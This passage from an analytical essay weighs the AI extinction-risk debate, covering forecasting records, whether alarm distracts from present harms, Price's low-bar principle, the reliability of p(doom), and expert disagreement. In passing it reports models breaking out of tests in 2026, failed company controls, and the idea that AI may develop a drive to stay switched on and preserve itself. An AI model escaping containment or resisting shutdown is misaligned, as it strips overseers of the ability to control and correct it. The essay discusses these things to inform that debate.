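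The forecasting prediction is more in doubt. The reply cited a projection that AI would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August and found a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had been about 20 points ahead. A tie is technically consistent with the prediction, but AI would not need to improve much more to refute it.

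Narayanan and Kapoor had answered some of these objections in their 2025 guide. They don't expect capabilities to hit a wall, so they told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or less sympathetic if someone announced a breakthrough the next day. Taken alone, this advice would mean that almost no news about AI could count against their theory. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

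In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. By their own test, their thesis is less secure than when they wrote the guide. They would reply that a self-improving system still has to wait for outside things such as permission and real-world adoption. That is true of curing a disease but less clearly true of breaking into a computer.

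Oliviahelens does not reject resilience, and suggests that their policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason: AI is abnormal, so defenders must not fall behind. An official can therefore protect a hospital's computers without deciding whether AI is normal. The disagreement matters much more in deciding whether to block a model.

### Systems that could not do what people thought

Overestimating AI can also lead an institution to trust a system that doesn't work. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* gives several examples. The healthcare software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside auditors found that it missed most cases and raised many false alarms. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used a screening tool to choose which families to investigate for mistreating children. Two years later it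 emerged that reports had overstated the tool's performance and that it made substantially more errors about Black families than about white ones.

Exaggeration can also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. A company may advertise a system as automated and accurate, then say after it fails that the system was never meant to make decisions without extensive human oversight. The paper recommends auditing systems independently, without taking the developer's claims for granted, and applying existing fraud and product liability law.

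But these buyers acted on promises about the tools, not on fear of extinction, and a buyer who thought AI was dangerous might have tested the tool more carefully. The paper warns that overestimating AI's capabilities also enables misguided policy, though its detailed cases concern products and research. A law aimed at superintelligence could fail in a similar way, by regulating an ability that systems lack while overlooking errors they make every day. The sepsis and child-welfare cases show that such errors are real, but they don't show that alarm causes anyone to overlook them.

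The paper does connect warnings to one other problem, the neglect of harms from current systems. It observes that work on preventing an existential threat from AGI has attracted massive funding, while groups that try to relieve those harms receive relatively little. Since money and researchers are limited, it argues, giving priority to some questions means neglecting others.

### The distraction hypothesis in premises

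Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to turn this complaint, which critics had mostly made in newspapers and interviews, into an explicit argument. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral referee, but readers can check its reasoning for themselves. In its reconstruction, the argument runs:

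1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their bills at possible future developments.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
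3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the first premise and doubt the second. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They attribute the growth in investment to ChatGPT, for much the same reasons that weaken the sales-pitch accusation.

They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates and that a push for self-regulation could distract from current harms. But tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and they usually played down risks. Wealth and existing power explain executives' prominence better than talk of extinction does. Academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

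Their evidence about how companies frame the discussion is weaker, because neither of their examples shows what executives emphasize when they speak to legislators. They point out that Google took an image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which shows that a company will react to a present harm that embarrasses it. They also note that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, which shows that a company may prefer silence about every kind of risk.

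AI-risk advocates have better examples on legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialized models. Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These politicians had clearly heard the warnings about extinction and still acted on other problems.

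Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum, since a person who worries about one danger from AI may start to notice others. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about current harms but useless against an AI takeover.

They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which seems right about the argument as they state it. But that argument requires all four effects, and a critic needs only one. If a single committee dropped a hearing on biased hiring software to hold one on superintelligence, talk of existential risk would have distracted it, even if investment and executives played no part. The deepfake bills Newsom signed don't rule this out, because nobody knows how many more he would have signed if the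 public had never heard that AI might cause human extinction.

### What 10,800 people made of the headlines

The best evidence on the distraction hypothesis concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each one, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

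Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

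In the first study, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up two judgments, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

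| Rating | Study | Scale | Change (β) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
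| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the evidence for this was weak on the ten-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study it rose. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

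One result supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Perhaps biased software seems less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third study, the estimate was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

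The third study's larger sample is a reason to trust it more, but it didn't repeat the second study exactly. It included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement rather than one from each category. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely under these conditions, but a small one is possible.

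Narayanan, one of the best-known skeptics, welcomed the study as a chance to admit he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from distraction among the groups that lobby for policy. He thought the second kind hadn't happened either, because since Biden's order the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. He still thinks that fear of superintelligence produces bad policy.

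### Hearings, grants and news coverage

The published test used only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news, and measured opinions immediately rather than months later. More importantly, a legislature can neglect a problem that voters still care about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee has ten days of hearings on AI and spends four on superintelligence. Only six are left for everything else, even if no voter has become less worried about bias. But if alarm leads the committee to hold sixteen days of hearings instead of ten, it can spend four on superintelligence and still have twelve for other harms. We can't tell from a survey which of these has happened.

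Swoboda and colleagues draw their evidence about institutions largely from a 2023 review by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the existential-risk camp. He reported that after that spring's alarms, members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. The main sign of crowding out was at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle current harms.

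Grunewald also analyzed Google searches. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by about as much. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He called this weak evidence because other events could have influenced both kinds of search and people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

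His figures on grants are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

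These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but foundations can take months to decide, and the boom in AI might have brought such groups even more money if nobody had been talking about extinction. The imbalance described in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* also doesn't show what donors would otherwise have funded. A donor who pays for alignment research because of a fear of extinction might otherwise have given the money to pandemic prevention, in which case work on biased algorithms would have lost nothing. To show diversion, a researcher would need to find donors who had cut their support for work on current harms to fund work on existential risk.

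Nobody appears to have repeated Grunewald's exercise for 2025 or 2026, and the more recent evidence is mostly testimony. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that Washington had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. If Congress fails to pass even these, the main obstacle may be Congress itself rather than competition between two kinds of harm.

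Sinha's claim that safety concerns took over the conversation in September 2026 is plausible for that month, when Coxon's thread was widely shared. It would be more worrying if those concerns had drawn attention away from present harms and that attention had not returned. Sinha also described a speech at the United Nations in which Trump said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Politicians can evidently use the advocates' vocabulary to argue for a race, which helps neither the advocates nor the victims of biased software.

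A better test would follow institutions through several bursts of alarm, such as those of spring 2023 and September 2026. Researchers could count hearings and news stories about each kind of harm before and after each burst, along with the staff regulators assigned to discrimination or fraud and the enforcement cases they brought. They would also need to know whether total attention to AI grew, because coverage of present harms could increase even as its share fell.

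Even with a precise count, a legislator would not know how to divide the time, because that depends on how likely extinction is. A single day of hearings on it is a waste if the chance is negligible, but four days out of ten may be too few if the chance is 10%. Grunewald came to think that the argument over distraction was itself a distraction, and that the two camps should argue about the size of the risks instead.

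## How much evidence a warning needs

Nobody has measured the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so arguments about the size of the risk soon become arguments about what to do without a measurement. Advocates tend to think a possible disaster on this scale deserves attention until someone shows it is extremely unlikely, while many skeptics think governments should leave people free to build AI until someone shows the danger is real.

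How much evidence an institution requires depends partly on which mistake it considers worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because sending a real one home could be fatal. A criminal court acquits some guilty people, because convicting the innocent seems worse. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who gives these examples, argues that scientists should also consider the consequences of being wrong. With AI, they could warn of harm that would not have come or fail to warn of harm that does. The two sides disagree about which mistake would be worse.

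### Price's principle

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) states the advocates' rule as a principle of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such talk fearmongering. Price takes no position on whether the editors were right about AI. He objects that they could not have had the expertise to be as certain as the principle requires. Because wrongly dismissing an existential risk would do so much harm, he puts the burden of proof on the people who dismiss it, even when they are experts.

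Price's main example is the *Challenger* disaster. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the rubber seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that freezing weather made it too dangerous to fly. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Price admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

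Price uses commercial aviation to estimate how low the risk threshold for AI should be. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three flights a year end in a serious accident, the risk is about 1 in 12 million per flight. Price rounds this to 1 in 10 million and calls it a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

Forecasters' estimates are far above that. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months estimating various risks to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the best exercise of its kind that they know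 of, although they don't trust the results. The participants gave these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate (25th percentile) | 0.25% | close to zero |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| High estimate (75th percentile) | 12% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median is about 38,000 times Price's rounded figure of 1 in 10 million, and the AI experts' median is about 300,000 times that figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because a flight lasts a few hours and the forecasts cover 78 years. But spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly over that period still gives about 1 in 20,000 a year, almost 500 times Price's figure.

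A threshold of 1 in 10 million is nearly impossible for a skeptic to meet. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that AI cannot cause extinction, but allows a 0.1% chance that the AI experts' median estimate of 3% is right. Their overall estimate should be 0.1% of 3%, or about 1 in 33,000, which is still hundreds of times too high. To get below the threshold, they would have to give the experts less than a 1 in 300,000 chance of being right. Few people can honestly claim to be that certain about any question on which specialists disagree.

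This is less damaging to skeptics than it seems, because Price introduces 1 in 10 million as the most risk that people should *accept*, then treats it as the threshold for taking a risk *seriously*. Taking a risk seriously may only mean paying some people to study it, while refusing to accept it could mean halting a technology that might cure diseases. His principle is convincing for research and inspections, which cost little even if the alarm turns out to be false, but it doesn't show that the same slight evidence would justify a ban.

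The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. If mathematicians can reduce the risk by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The multiplication is correct, since 0.1% of the world's population is about eight million people. Nobody knows whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, or at all, but a guess is good enough for deciding whether to sit on a panel.

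### Reasons a state can defend in public

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with decisions that impose much heavier burdens. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops a company from releasing an open-weight model, it owes the company an explanation, and an expert's estimate of a 10% risk is not enough unless the expert can explain the figure. If two people said there was an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence before discussing the number.

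Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies. They also accept that people can, in principle, give probabilities for events that have never happened. Some skeptics go further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records the view that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and known mechanisms. Under that rule, nobody could have estimated the risk of the first nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor make the narrower objection that nobody has yet justified any particular p(doom) in one of the three ways that could convince a doubter.

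A forecaster could estimate the probability of an event from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters can compare even an unusual political event, such as a country leaving the eurozone, with failed negotiations and broken treaties. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these reveals much about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

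A tested theory could serve as evidence in place of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large one will hit. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them.

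Finally, a forecaster's record is not enough reason to trust an estimate of AI risk that the forecaster cannot explain. Skill at predicting elections is no reason to trust someone's forecasts on a very different subject, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports later results from the 2022 tournament. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it doesn't show whose views to trust.

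Advocates and skeptics agree on much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers that advocates worry about, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Other estimates look more exact than they are. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forecaster explains that most of the rise in his figure over the past year came from a change in his method rather than from new evidence. He had decided that his old adjustment, which lowered the number by more than a factor of ten, was "completely wrong".

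The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey linked to the tournament, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% with one wording and about 1 in 15 million with another. Price's bar of 1 in 10 million lies between the two, so the wording could determine whether the public's estimate met it.

Yet such numbers do reach policy proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its case partly with personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe from Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Dario Amodei (10–25%). These figures are fair evidence that well-informed people are worried, but they would be poor evidence that the risk is 20% rather than 2%, a difference that matters to a government deciding how much to give up.

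### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record could never reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event whose real chance is one in a million. They estimate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

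The calculation is worth repeating, because the answer depends heavily on one assumption. A log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability *p* is below ε = 0.01. On such an event, F's expected advantage is:

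- *p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) under the log rule;
- (ε − *p*)² under the Brier rule.

Averaged over all events, including those on which the two agree, the advantage is about ε²/4 (0.000025) for the log score and ε³/3 (0.00000033) for the Brier score.

These tiny advantages have to show through a great deal of luck. F's log score on a single event has a variance of 0.25, and its Brier score has a variance of about 0.039. G's variances are almost the same. If F and G forecast *different* events, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume, their luck is independent and the variances add up. For F to finish ahead 95% of the time, F's average advantage must be at least 1.645 standard deviations of the difference between their average scores. The number of forecasts each of them needs is therefore

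*N* = 1.645² × 2 × variance ÷ advantage².

This gives about 2.2 billion for the log score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor got lower figures because they kept only the powers of ε (1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶) and dropped the constants, so they understated how hard the task is under their own assumption.

But people in a forecasting tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts and get identical scores on 99% of events, so luck on those events would not affect the comparison. Their scores would differ only on the rare events, and the variance of the difference between their scores would fall to about ε²/4 per event for the log score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. F would need roughly 110,000 forecasts under the log rule and 80,000 under the Brier rule. If the organizers asked only about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100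 forecasts would be enough under either rule.

A simpler check is to count how many of the events G forecasts happen. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, G's estimates are probably too high, because that would occur only about 5% of the time if 1% were right. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare risks "empirically undetectable".

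Even 1,100 questions about rare events would be far more than the 172 questions, on all subjects, in the whole 2022 tournament. A forecaster who passed such a test would have shown skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures, not superintelligence. The objection about reference classes therefore still holds, and it is stronger than the argument about F and G.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates upward. Under the log rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to avoid very low numbers. But the higher estimate can still be correct. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should answer about 1%, the average of the two.

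### In defense of numbers

Forecasters reply that everyone makes predictions about AI, and that avoiding numbers only makes the predictions vaguer. "Negligible" may mean 1% to one reader and one in a billion to another. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good counterexample in Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom), or estimated chance of AI catastrophe, was only 15%. But the misunderstanding came to light because she gave a number. If she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she thought catastrophe was that likely.

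Probabilities also let people follow how opinion changes as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022. Two days earlier, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia will not invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. However, invasions have many precedents, and this question had an answer within weeks.

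Forecasts of extinction can at least be tied to events people will be able to observe. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will black out the United States for a day at 1%, while an advocate puts them at 10% and 80%. Under the laws of probability, a blackout could raise the skeptic's estimate of extinction as much as a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, but the advocate's to at most 12.5%. The skeptic would have more to explain if the blackout happened, having thought it much less likely, and the advocate would have more to explain if it never did.

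Some forecasters now focus on such smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor might well approve, since they recommend forecasting AI's capabilities and economic effects instead of extinction.

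The panel's longer forecasts are no easier to justify to a doubter than the figures from 2022. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The difference between the two figures shows how much experts think the speed of progress matters.

Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to get rough, disputed probabilities from experts' judgments, because they have to choose, and doing nothing is also a choice. This argument is right but incomplete. A government that leaves AI alone is betting that the risk is small, even if it never writes down a number. But the engineers knew how rubber behaves in the cold, which is much closer to a tested theory than anything available for superintelligence.

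Officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which even a perfect p(doom) leaves out, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. For asteroids, people can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes and then ask how much a deflection program would reduce it. AI has no such natural baseline, because people create the danger, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of building a useful product. Two forecasters may both estimate 10% even though one assumes that governments will step in and the other assumes that they won't.

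In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says he thinks the trouble comes from forcing two kinds of uncertainty into one number. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Someone might guess that the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides. But the evidence positively supports only one star in six, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and rolling the die more carefully won't reduce it.

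Two people can both say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25% while having very different amounts of evidence. The first might have firm evidence, with 25% of their confidence supporting catastrophe and 75% opposing it. The second might have almost none, with 0.1% supporting catastrophe, 0.3% opposing it and 99.6% representing ignorance. The second person also says 25% because the evidence they do have favors safety by three to one, but their Belief is 0.1% and their Plausibility is 99.7%.

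Lohn's two measures help explain why the two sides argue about different questions. Price asks whether anyone can rule out a catastrophe, which concerns Plausibility. Narayanan and Kapoor want positive evidence before the state restricts anyone, so their question is about Belief. An official could accept both that an AI catastrophe is highly plausible and that the evidence for it is thin. But Plausibility alone is too weak a test, because anything nobody has studied scores high on it, including Narayanan and Kapoor's example of aliens.

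Davila Montenegro argues that precaution can come before a precise probability if there is a credible mechanism for severe harm, which is a sensible extra requirement. The break-outs of summer 2026 show part of such a mechanism, but not how a model would get from escaping a test to killing everyone. By this standard, the evidence is already good for stricter containment of models, but much weaker for measures that only make sense if extinction is likely.

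### Pascal's mugging

If even tiny probabilities count when the stakes are high enough, anyone can justify any demand by describing a terrible enough disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. Suppose the wallet holds 10 coins, the mugger promises 100 trillion, and Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he will keep his promise. The expected payment is 100 coins, so if Pascal simply maximizes expected value, he hands over the wallet. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can promise more.

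Narayanan and Kapoor think some reasoning about AI has this form. Some people count extinction as the loss of every human life that might ever exist, which makes it unfathomably bad. On that view, preventing it is everyone's top priority at all times, however unlikely it is. Even if we count only the eight billion people alive today, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A government that took this figure literally would have to consider stopping AI development.

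Price accepts that his principle could prohibit almost anything if people applied it to every claimed disaster. He answers that people should consider the expertise of those who raise the concern, and a mugger has none. He adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so nobody is asking governments to act on one chance in a trillion.

The second answer rebuts anyone who dismisses all concern about AI as a mugging. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about the chance of tossing eight heads in a row, and people often pay to avoid risks of that size. But this answer relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. If those numbers are only guesses, "the claimed probability is 3%" is better than the mugger's word mainly because it comes from people who know the subject, so Price's two answers both depend on the claim that the experts deserve a hearing.

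The principle is also less useful as a guide near Price's threshold. There is surely more than a 1 in 10 million chance that AI will help to prevent a deadly pandemic, so delaying AI might cause a catastrophe too. When developing AI and delaying it both carry a small probability of disaster, the official has to judge which probability is larger, and setting a low threshold doesn't help with that judgment.

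### Why the experts disagree

Experts disagree about AI risk, which makes it harder to rely on their judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, after the tournament, the organizers brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to find out why they differed. Lohn puts the skeptics' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group's at 25%, a 250-fold difference. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from views of the world that went well beyond AI.

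The tournament itself had changed few minds, despite months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of being proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

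Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a different explanation. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies, about two-thirds from academics and 9% from AI safety researchers. The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

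The first group knew less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them.

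That may be true of some people, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the idea of an AI takeover silly have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Skeptics could make the same argument about the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

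Field also had participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of skepticism, reading a warning should have had more effect, although people can learn only so much from a short excerpt. The response rate was 10%, so the sample may also overrepresent people who already cared about the subject.

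Most of the survey's respondents (77%) thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that these risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. These people apparently use something like Price's low bar for attention while doubting the alarm itself, and the two views are consistent.

### Whether each side meets its own standard

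Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains several forecasts that would fail their own test. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That claim compares the chance of catastrophe with and without restrictions, and they have no reference class, tested theory or record to support it either. They also call Khan's 15% about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies that about 0.015% would be right. A reader asked in the comments how they could be so sure that restrictions were a mistake if nobody could estimate the risk.

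They can partly defend examining only the reasons forecasters might overestimate the danger, because only high estimates are being used to argue for limits on freedom. They think someone who wants to leave people alone has less to justify. This is reasonable when a government is considering whether to restrict a company's release of a model, but it doesn't support the separate claim that restrictions would raise the risk of extinction. That claim needs its own evidence.

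They also recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. The same reader replied that a policy should also help if the risk is high. Better defenses against cyberattacks would clearly help if the risk were negligible, but if it is high, they would have to stop a system much more capable than the defenders. The failure of OpenAI's own controls in 2026 is a reason to doubt that they could.

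Few advocates apply the low bar to their own proposals. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would need enforcement, and enforcing it against an unwilling nuclear power could start a war. Nobody can show that the chance of this is below 1 in 10 million. By Price's principle, then, people who propose a halt must take the danger seriously and bear the burden of proof if they want to dismiss it. They can answer that a 10% chance of extinction from AI outweighs a much smaller chance of nuclear war. But that comparison depends on whether the 10% is right, so clearing the low bar is no longer enough.

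## How past warnings and past dismissals have fared

Both sides have made some predictions whose dates have passed, so these can be checked, unlike an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction. Many of the dated predictions were about capability, meaning what AI systems would be able to do, while others were about the resulting harm to people. A forecaster can do well at predicting capability and badly at predicting harm, or the reverse.

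### The Olympiad medal and other surprises

The 2022 tournament that produced the extinction estimates also included short-term questions, 38 of which had answers by September 2025. One was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of language models. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

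The AI experts were also more worried about extinction, so an advocate might conclude that they are probably right about that too. But all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one mistake than four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters in green technology, which made them less accurate there. Climate experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

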